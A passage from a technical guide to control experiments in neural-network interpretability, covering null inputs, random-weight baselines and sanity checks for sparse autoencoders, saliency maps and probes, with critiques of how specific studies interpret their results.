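The added vectors recovered about a third of the lost performance in the two Llama models, somewhat less in Mistral and nearly two thirds in Qwen. When only a quarter of the activations were set to zero, adding the vectors made Llama 3 8B and Mistral slightly worse.

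These results are evidence that part of the error from removing small activations is the same across inputs, since a constant vector can't correct anything else. They don't show that the original models contain spontaneous neurons or depend on a background signal.

### Checking the mean on a second corpus

A mean over one corpus is not a mean over all inputs. Suppose a unit averages $m_A$ on corpus $A$ and $m_B$ on corpus $B$. If a researcher treats $m_A$ as the unit's constant part, its average squared deviation from that constant on corpus $B$ is

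$$\operatorname{Var}_B + (m_B - m_A)^2$$

For example, if a unit averages 6.5 on news articles and 2.5 on computer code, and its variance on code is 4, then its mean squared deviation on code from the news mean is 4 + (6.5 − 2.5)² = 20. Four fifths of that comes from using the wrong mean.

To check whether the constant is specific to corpus $A$, the researcher can first compare the mean activations on two halves of $A$, which shows how much they differ by chance. If the part is really constant, the means on $A$ and $B$, $m_A$ and $m_B$, should differ by about as little. The researcher can then run the network on $B$ twice, with the activations fixed at $m_A$ and then at $m_B$. If only the run with $m_A$ performs badly, the constant is specific to $A$.

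Several of these studies ran a version of this test. Hassid and colleagues replaced the averages from each task's own texts with averages from a different dataset, and no score changed by more than 0.01. When Xu and colleagues trained their vectors on web text instead of Wikipedia, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 7.83 to 7.95 for Llama 3 8B and from 5.86 to 5.94 for Mistral. Both models still did better than without the vectors, but Mistral lost more than half of the benefit.

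Both groups computed the averages for massive activations on the RedPajama corpus and tested them on Wikipedia, web pages and books. RedPajama includes all three kinds of text, so this is a fairly easy test. Code, another language or a chat format would be a harder test if it wasn't included in the averages.

Song and Zhong also tested GPT-2 on computer code and BLOOM on random tokens. The position parts again occupied about 10 to 12 dimensions and varied smoothly. However, the number of dimensions and the smoothness would stay the same if all the vectors rotated together, so showing that the position parts are constant requires comparing the vectors directly across corpora.

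Later text can't affect the first position, so a researcher can check every possible input there, one for each token in the vocabulary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this in seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations, and the share was at least 98% in every model. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The second position in Llama 2 7B has about a billion possible inputs, so researchers have to sample them.

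## Feed the model noise and shuffled inputs

An average over natural inputs shows what stays constant across them, but the constancy could come from something the inputs share, such as grammar in the texts given to a language model. Null inputs test this by removing the shared content.

### Running the control

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose inputs that lack the content the claim is about. For a claim about objects in images, use images without objects.
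2. Match these inputs to the real ones in other ways that could affect the result, such as length, contrast, token frequencies or the size of the embeddings.
3. Run the network on equally many inputs of each kind and record activations at the same layers and positions.
4. Apply the same analysis to both recordings, including any SAE training.
5. Compare the results, and note which inputs each score comes from. An SAE can learn from noise and still get its score from photographs.

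Matching takes the most care. To replace token embeddings with noise, for example, a researcher can measure the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the trained embeddings and draw

$$e = m + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. These vectors have typical sizes and typical correlations between entries, but they don't correspond to any token.

Images are harder, because neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors and independent noise lacks this similarity. Phase randomization, which neuroscientists use to make surrogate brain signals, also works on photographs. It keeps the correlations between pixels and removes the objects.

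### Sparse autoencoders trained on noise

Suresh and colleagues ran their noise experiment on a version of CLIP, a vision model trained on 1.4 billion image-caption pairs. They drew every pixel value independently from a standard Gaussian, cut off values beyond ±3 and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. They used 1.3 million noise images, the same as the number of training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Each of CLIP's 12 layers had its own SAE.

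The noise images match the photographs in number and size, but not in pixel statistics. Their pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.17, while CLIP's preprocessing is designed for about 0.27. CLIP divides each image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The average brightness of a noise patch has a standard deviation of only about 0.005, so every noise image is an almost uniform gray at the scale of patches.

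The researchers applied their two tests to a random sample of latents from each layer. For the first, *semantic purity*, they took the 16 photographs that activated a latent most, out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The latent passed if the CLIP text embeddings of those photographs' labels had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75. For the second, *steerability*, they searched for a multiple of the latent's direction that worked well, then added it for 32 unrelated photographs. The latent passed only if this changed CLIP's label to the latent's most common label for all 32.

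Suresh and colleagues report that a "very large portion" of the latents were pure. A smaller number were also steerable, particularly in the early and middle layers. The latents responded to different features at different depths. At layer 3, one responded to the last patch in each row and another to repetitive textures. At layer 6, some responded to furry dogs or cheeseburgers, and at layer 12, some responded to jack-o'-lanterns, elephants or cats' faces.

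They also trained a second set of SAEs from different random starting weights and measured the overlap, defined as the number of concepts both SAEs found divided by the number at least one of them found. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. If both SAEs find equally many concepts, an overlap of 14% means that about a quarter of each SAE's concepts appear in the other, and 35% means about half.

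The researchers interpret the dip as a sign that CLIP's middle layers explore a wide range of possible concepts. But CLIP's weights were fixed, so both SAEs learned from the same kind of activations, and their disagreement arose during SAE training. Training settings also varied between layers, with learning rates up to 100 times higher in some than in others. To attribute the dip to CLIP's response to noise, the researchers would need to compare it with the overlap between pairs of SAEs trained on photographs, which could dip at the same layers.

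They conclude that transformers impose learned concepts on inputs that contain none. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article from Mila, the researchers' institute, compares this to a person seeing familiar shapes in clouds. The article attributes the concepts found in noise to a language model, but only the vision model received pure noise.

### Would random directions pass the same tests?

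The SAEs learned their directions from noise, but those directions were interpreted using photographs. A latent could therefore be strongly active on photographs of elephants and barely active on noise. Neither test checks whether noise that activates the elephant latent moves CLIP's output toward elephants.

Many directions might pass the purity test, wherever they came from. Suppose the average activations of ImageNet's 1,000 categories along some direction follow a normal distribution. The highest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If photographs within a category vary much less than that, the top 16 photographs will come from a few categories. Similar categories also tend to have similar activations, so those few will often be related. This is especially likely for dogs, since about 120 of the categories are breeds. The published examples include latents for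 dogs or parts of dogs at layers 6, 7, 8 and 11.

Earlier findings conflict on how meaningful random directions are. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that the images with the highest activations along a random direction had as much in common as the images that most activated a single unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by applying a random rotation to 256 units of an image network. The later journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that individual units matched most concepts better than random combinations of units did.

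The difference may come from what each study counted as meaningful. *Network Dissection* compared the image regions that activated a unit with regions that people had labeled, which is stricter than asking whether the top images look related. Semantic purity is closer to the looser standard, as is the index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which averages the similarity between a direction's top images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that top images may show only one of several things a unit responds to, and that some noise patterns activate units strongly without resembling anything.

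Steerability is a harder test, but it also needs a baseline. Adding a direction moves activations toward those of its top photographs, so if those photographs share a label, some change toward that label is likely. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* that 10% to 15% of neurons and SAE features in CLIP were steerable, so a direction can be steerable without coming from any SAE, including one trained on noise.

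Suresh and colleagues intended the two tests to rule out artifacts of the SAE, but they don't apply them to random directions in the paper or its appendices. This matters because Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that language-model SAEs with random directions can score nearly as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

A suitable control would run both tests on random directions drawn with the same covariance as the noise activations, using the same search for the best multiple. It should also include the average label similarity for 16 random photographs, since CLIP's vectors for unrelated labels may already be fairly similar.

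If random directions passed as often as the noise latents, the results would still reflect how CLIP learned to organize photographs, because an untrained network wouldn't turn a photograph's label into "elephant." But the results wouldn't depend on the noise. If the noise latents passed much more often, that would be good evidence that noise activates learned structure in particular.

### Noise in place of token embeddings

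*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* includes a noise control that seems to contradict the CLIP result. The control replaces Pythia's token embeddings with standard Gaussian vectors, drawn anew for every token, so two occurrences of the same word receive unrelated vectors. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE.

A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts where it was most active. The model then judged whether the tokens highlighted in a text fit the explanation. The noise latents scored close to chance (0.5), with published examples between 0.46 and 0.57, while examples from the normal network ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

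The researchers had expected this result. When every embedding is random, the activations contain no information about which words are in the text, so an explanation based on words can't predict them. The control confirms that the scoring procedure gives low scores when there is nothing to find. It also shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence by itself, because the language model described many of these latents fluently, often as responding to prepositions and articles.

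The CLIP and Pythia results are compatible because the two groups scored their latents on different inputs:

| | CLIP experiment | Pythia control |
|---|---|---|
| What the noise replaces | Pixels | Token embeddings |
| What the SAE learns from | Activations on noise | Activations on noise |
| What the latents are scored on | Activations on photographs | Activations on noise |
| What a high score shows | The direction is meaningful for photographs | The latent's activity follows the words |
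| Score expected by chance | Unknown | 0.5 |

Each group could run the other's test. The Pythia researchers could run normal text through the network and score the same noise latents on those activations. Some latents might then have clear explanations, as in CLIP. Suresh and colleagues could explain a CLIP latent using half of the noise images that activate it, then test the explanation on the other half. An explanation such as "elephants" would probably fail, but one about brightness in a particular patch might work.

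The noise also differs in size from the trained embeddings. A standard Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries, the width of the largest Pythia model in the study, has a length of about 64. If the trained embeddings are much shorter, the noise can dominate the residual stream for many layers, because each layer only adds to what is already there. This could be one reason the SAEs in many cases reconstructed these activations much worse than normal ones. Drawing the noise with the mean and covariance of the real embeddings would remove this uncertainty.

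### Shuffling increases the number of active latents

Suresh and colleagues also trained SAEs on photographs and normal text, then ran the networks on shuffled versions of both. For text, they split each passage into sections of a fixed number of words and shuffled the sections. The table gives the average number of active latents (L0) at several of Pythia-160M's 12 layers.

| Layer | Normal text | 30-word sections | 10-word sections | 6-word sections | 2-word sections | Single words |
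|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 39 | 44 |
| 9 | 68 | 71 | 80 | 91 | 130 | 149 |
| 11 | 32 | 34 | 41 | 50 | 76 | 86 |
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

The effect is large and grows as the sections get shorter. The researchers locate it in the middle layers, but the largest absolute increase is at layer 9 of 12, and the largest relative increase is at layer 11, where L0 rises by a factor of 2.7.

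The effect in CLIP is much weaker. Shuffling 28-by-28-pixel squares raised L0 at layer 6 by 4%, from 966 to 1,004, and L0 rose by no more than 8 at any other layer. These SAEs were hardly sparse. The one at layer 6 used more latents to describe an activation than the 768 entries the activation contains. With so many latents active at once, it is hard to treat each one as a concept that the network found in the image.

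Another problem with the image shuffling is that the squares don't line up with CLIP's 32-pixel patches. The cuts between 28-pixel squares go through all 49 patches, so every patch contains an artificial edge between unrelated pieces of the photograph. With 56-pixel squares, the cuts go through 33 patches, and with 112-pixel squares, 13. L0 at layer 6 increased by 38, 21 and 8 respectively, roughly in proportion to the number of patches with cuts. The extra latents may therefore be a response to the edges, which would make them input-driven. Shuffling 32-pixel squares would avoid this, because every patch would keep its original content.

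### Is the sparse autoencoder off its training distribution?

An SAE trained only on normal text was not trained on activations from shuffled text. A higher L0 on shuffled text might mean that the network is using more concepts, but it might also mean that the SAE's dictionary fits these activations badly and needs more entries to describe them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same effect to detect inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

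Suresh and colleagues encouraged sparsity with an $L_1$ penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active latents during training but sets no limit on activations for new inputs. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) warns that such penalties can allow many weak activations on unfamiliar inputs. These can raise L0, which counts a latent with strength 0.01 the same as one with strength 10.

A small change in the activations could produce a large change in L0. The SAE for Pythia's layer 9 has 24,576 latents, and a latent is active when its encoder output is above zero. Suppose these outputs follow a normal distribution whose mean is far enough below zero that 68 latents are active on average. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by 11%, the average rises to 149, the value for shuffled words. Real encoder outputs aren't normally distributed, so this calculation only illustrates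 how sensitive L0 can be.

One result in the appendix fits this explanation. The researchers tried to predict which photographs CLIP would label incorrectly, using only the number of active latents at layer 6. They scored the predictor by how often it ranked a mislabeled photograph above a correctly labeled one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The count alone reached 64.8%, while a predictor that used which latents were active reached 64.5%. If mistakes came from particular false concepts, knowing which latents were active should have helped. A general measure of how unusual the photograph is would explain the result just as well.

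Researchers could separate the explanations with a few additional measurements:

- The SAE's reconstruction error on shuffled inputs, which Suresh and colleagues don't report. A large increase would show that the dictionary fits badly.
- The number of latents above a minimum strength. If the increase disappears, it consisted of weak activations.
- The L0 of a new SAE trained on activations from shuffled text, with the same share of variance explained. If this SAE needs no more latents than the original needs on normal text, the increase came from the SAE.

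If L0 stayed high in the third test, that would show only that activations on shuffled text are harder to describe sparsely. To claim that the extra latents represent concepts, researchers would still need to show that changing them affects the network's output as their labels suggest.

### The 2026 follow-up

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) largely adopts the off-distribution explanation. The researchers treat a high L0 or a high reconstruction error as a sign that an input is far from what the network learned in training. They also say their method doesn't need any individual latent to be interpretable, a more cautious position than the 2025 paper's.

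Their main experiment has better controls than the word shuffling. They trained a small version of GPT-2, which read text one character at a time, on simple children's stories written by a language model. The stories contained essentially no typos. They then added one typo to a chosen share of the words, without changing the length of any word. The typos therefore couldn't change how the text divided into tokens, although they can in an ordinary language model. When every word had a typo, the number of different latents active over a text rose by nearly 30% at layer 6.

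This figure isn't comparable with the doubling in Pythia, because it counts every latent that activates anywhere in a text, while the Pythia figure is an average over positions.

The follow-up combines the two signs in what it calls an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $Dz$ is the SAE's reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, its median on the training data. The second term gives more weight to rare latents, where $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. A latent active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, compared with 2.2 for one active on 10%. The formula multiplies each weight by the latent's strength, so many very weak activations no longer have much influence.

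Clean stories scored 528 on average. Adding typos to half of the words raised the average to 569, and text by Shakespeare scored 600. Shakespeare's plays are full of meaning, so a high score can't be a sign that the network is inventing concepts where there are none.

The researchers compared the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an activation is from the average, adjusted for the usual spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance uses no SAE or concepts. With typos in 80% of the words, the energy score separated altered from clean text with a success rate of 99.9%, compared with 98.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. With typos in 20%, the rates were 81.5% and 76.2%. Most of the information in the energy score is therefore available without a dictionary of concepts, although the SAE adds some.

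In the follow-up, three more SAEs with different random starting weights gave nearly the same distribution of energy scores, even though individual latents can differ a lot between SAEs trained on the same data. Claims about the overall score are therefore more reliable than claims about any one latent.

In larger models, typos also reduced accuracy. With typos in 75% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and about 10% more latents were active. The researchers suggest that the extra latents may distract the model. But typos could lower accuracy by making words harder to recognize, and separately increase the number of active latents by moving activations away from the SAE's training data.

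The network and the SAE were trained on the same clean stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the input being unfamiliar to the network from the effect of it being unfamiliar to the SAE. A follow-up could train one network on clean text and another on text with typos, then train two SAEs on each network, one with clean inputs and one with typos. If L0 rises only in the SAEs trained on clean inputs, regardless of which text the network was trained on, then the SAE is the cause.

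### Predicting hallucinations

The 2025 paper also connects its results to hallucination, in which a model's output includes claims the input doesn't support. The researchers had Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google chat model, summarize 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). For each article, the researchers recorded the highest strength each of 16,384 latents reached on any token, then used a linear method to predict the summary's score from these values.

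At layer 11, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.271 on held-out articles. The researchers could also predict whether a score was above or below the median with 73% accuracy. At layer 18, the latents didn't help predict the scores.

These articles contained no noise or shuffled text, so the result doesn't show that hallucination has the same cause as the earlier findings. The researchers would need to show, for example, that the same latents become active on shuffled text and predict hallucination. The predictions may also rely on simple properties such as length. A latent's highest activation over a text tends to increase with the text's length, and longer articles may be harder to summarize. Comparing the predictions with those from a predictor that uses only an article's length and vocabulary would show how much the activations add.

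The researchers compared their method with five existing ways to detect hallucinations, and it did better on three of four question-answering tests. However, only their method learns from examples of hallucinations, so a text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

They then selected the 10 latents that mattered most for the predictions and set them to zero while Gemma processed the article. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, so only these latents changed. Among the 252 articles with the highest hallucination scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

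Part of this drop would probably occur with any change to the model. The researchers chose these articles because their summaries had scored badly, and a different summary of the same article would often do better by chance. Suppose the average score over all articles were 0.40, and the scores of two different summaries of the same article had a correlation of 0.6. A new summary of the worst articles would then score on average

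$$0.40 + 0.6 \times (0.91 - 0.40) \approx 0.71$$

even if the change did nothing to prevent hallucination. These two values are invented, but they show that a drop of this size needs a control. The researchers could set 10 other latents to zero, chosen to have similar strengths, and compare the drop. They could also report what happens to articles whose summaries were already faithful, because chance would make those worse. The paper includes neither comparison.

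### Choosing a null input

Besides the information they leave in place, null inputs have practical problems that can affect the result.

| Null input | What the network still receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Image size, patch positions, average brightness | All patches look almost the same on average |
| Phase-randomized photographs | The above, plus correlations between nearby pixels | The result can resemble clouds or fabric |
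| Noise embeddings | Text length, token positions | The vectors may be too large or too small |
| Uniformly random tokens | Real tokens, text length | Most tokens are rare, and few repeat |
| Tokens drawn by frequency | The above, plus which tokens are common | Common tokens repeat by chance |
| Shuffled words | Vocabulary, and so most of the topic | Words can divide into different tokens |
| Empty prompt | Start token and any template | There is only one input, so nothing varies |

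Repeated tokens matter because induction heads respond to them. In a text of 512 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 2.6 pairs of tokens match on average, so these heads have almost nothing to copy. If a researcher draws tokens by frequency instead, common ones such as "the" and the comma occur many times, and the heads can become active. A researcher who uses only uniform sampling could wrongly conclude that induction heads need meaningful text rather than repeated tokens.

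Random tokens may also resemble some of the model's training data. Text from the web includes encoded data, lists of product codes and broken pages, and a language model can learn to handle such material differently from ordinary text. After a few dozen random tokens, the model's predictions may reflect that the text is garbled. The later activations would then be a learned response to garbled text and wouldn't show what the network does without information. Comparing early and late positions in the same random text can reveal this.

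Running the model on an empty prompt measures the contribution of the start token and template, but an empty prompt is only one input, and computing a correlation or training an SAE requires many.

Testing several null inputs, each removing more structure than the last, can show what a finding depends on. Suppose a group of latents is active on 40% of tokens in normal text, 38% in shuffled text, 12% in text sampled by token frequency, and 11% in text sampled uniformly from the vocabulary. Word order and token frequency make little difference. Activity drops most between shuffled text and text sampled by frequency, where the words no longer come from the same document, so the latents probably respond to topic.

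## Randomise the weights and keep the inputs

This control runs real inputs through a network with random weights, whereas null inputs remove the content and keep the learned weights. If a method still finds structure in the random network, that structure comes from the data, the architecture or the method. The trained network may have learned something similar, but the method's output alone can't show that it has.

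### Saliency maps that ignore the model

The control became well known through work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the classifier at all. They re-initialized the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels.

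The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. It changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones, so it would be little help in debugging a classifier.

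For maps that multiply the gradient by the input, the answer depended on the comparison. With signs ignored, the maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The value at pixel $i$ is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

where $S$ is the class score. On a handwritten digit with a black background, $x_i = 0$ everywhere outside the digit, so the map is zero there for any weights. The digit's shape comes from the input.

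The architecture can also produce convincing saliency maps without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one random 3-by-3 filter. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern differs between an edge and a uniform area. The map therefore highlights edges, much as a classical edge detector does.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by randomising the labels instead of the weights. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No fact about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on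 real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains 0.1 points on real tags and over 20 on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags probably comes from its capacity to memorize. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

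Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The problem was worse in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the paper's least selective probe by this measure, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the activations may contain the information the task requires.

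*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for natural language. In real tagging, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's tag.

Researchers can reduce such problems by designing the control around the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a particular state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5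 7B. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property," but the layer under study may not have learned that property. If trained embeddings place nouns near other nouns and random layers preserve this grouping, a linear probe can still learn real tags more easily than random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore present control tasks as a complement to random-weight controls.

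### Face and number units without training

Neuroscientists have used untrained networks to ask whether selectivity for faces requires experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet, an early image network, random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

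The threshold was $p < 0.001$ with no correction for multiple tests. About 43 units would pass by chance, half of them by responding less to faces, so the number found is roughly ten times what chance predicts. The units also responded more to new faces than to non-face images, and scrambling the faces removed this difference. They therefore seem to respond to the layout of a face, which random filters can detect in images without any learning.

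The number of face units hardly changed when the researchers varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value. This may be a weak test. If the biases are zero and a unit outputs $\max(0, x)$, doubling all the weights in a layer only doubles its outputs, so every unit keeps its preferences. In an earlier abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) instead randomly permuted the weights of AlexNet and reported face units.

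Two studies from 2026 reached a different conclusion. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* found candidate face and scene units in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper image network, but the units' preferences did not carry over to other image sets. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* found selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones. It counted a unit as selective only if its response to the preferred category exceeded its response to every other category at about $p < 10^{-11}$. The disagreement could come from the architecture, the images or the threshold. If many units had only a weak preference, they would pass the 2021 test but fail this stricter one.

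*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) found many units in an untrained network that preferred a particular number of dots, and about a third of them preferred zero. But the preferences clustered at the lowest and highest numbers, and responses varied more than in the trained network. Training changed how the units were tuned, which counting the selective units would not reveal.

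### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues ran the same kind of control on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained a new SAE for each version of a model and each layer they studied. Besides the trained model, they used three random versions:

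- **Initial weights:** the published weights from before the first training step.
- **Re-randomized, including embeddings:** new Gaussian values, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomized, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores stay as trained.

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. It had 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries, and exactly 32 were active at a time. The researchers scored the latents as in their noise control. Llama 3.1 70B explained each latent, then judged whether highlighted tokens fit the explanation. They call this test *fuzzing* and report its AUROC. In a second test, *detection*, the model judges which texts contain activating tokens.

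In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise-embedding control stayed close to chance. Detection results were similar. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The random versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the noise control on standard measures of reconstruction.

These results held across several dictionary sizes and, for two of the models, after ten times as much SAE training. But the explanation score was also insensitive to differences that should matter. In Pythia-1B, an SAE with twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at once reconstructed the activations much worse, but its latents got similar explanation scores.

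The published examples suggest why random models score well. In one random version, a latent at layer 24 was active on the word "tasks," and its explanation described nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs." The explanation is broader than what the latent detects, but the test would rarely reveal this, because few non-activating tokens are words such as "responsibilities." The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B have 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the model's vocabulary, so many latents could each respond to a single token.

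### Token entropy separates them

To measure how specific a latent is, Heap and colleagues looked at which tokens it responds to in its most activating texts. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

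Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents responded to words indiscriminately, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of an abstract concept.

Entropy is more informative when combined with the explanation score. In random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. The trained model also had latents with high entropy and good scores, which respond to many different tokens in a way that a single explanation covers. These latents are better candidates for something the model learned than latents chosen by score alone.

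Entropy can still underestimate what a model has learned. A latent that is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers has zero entropy, but its activation depends on the surrounding words. A researcher could find such latents by holding the token fixed and testing whether activation changes with context.

### Why random networks give readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. Both involve *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its activations have entries. This works if only a few features are present at a time.

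One explanation is that random networks *preserve* superposition already present in the input. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many rare features, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The feature strengths in $z$ stay the same, and only the directions change. If "tasks" had direction $d$, it now has direction $Wd$, which a new SAE can learn just as well. Real layers are not linear, but a random feed-forward network also preserved the structure in a small example with three features in two dimensions.

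The other explanation is that random networks *amplify* this structure or even create it. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs. They did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread. SAEs trained on the inputs described the structured data much more sparsely than the noise. For the outputs, the difference was small, so the random network's output looked fairly sparse with either input. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

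If amplification is strong, a sparse description is poor evidence that the data contained sparse features. The toy experiments support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers. Running noise embeddings through a random transformer would help decide between them. Good sparse reconstructions would point to amplification, since the noise contains no sparse features for the network to preserve.

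### A random dictionary on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the arrangement by keeping the trained model and randomizing part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and training can change only when latents are active.
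- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

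| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test finds the latent that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test uses latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. On a separate test of explanations, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

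No single restricted SAE matches full training on every measure, and the paper's main comparison picks the best restricted version separately for each one. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version was trained only three times, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

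Some of the editing results are too close to tell the SAEs apart. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama scored 0.485 for editing even though it had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance.

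"Random" also overstates how little the soft-frozen SAE can learn. A direction at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$, so $d$ can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature is almost certain to lie outside the region within 0.8 of any starting direction, which is true but doesn't rule out this partial alignment. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves room for a similarity of about 0.31. It lowered explained variance to 0.691 but editing only to 0.681, which supports their view that these scores need little learning of directions.

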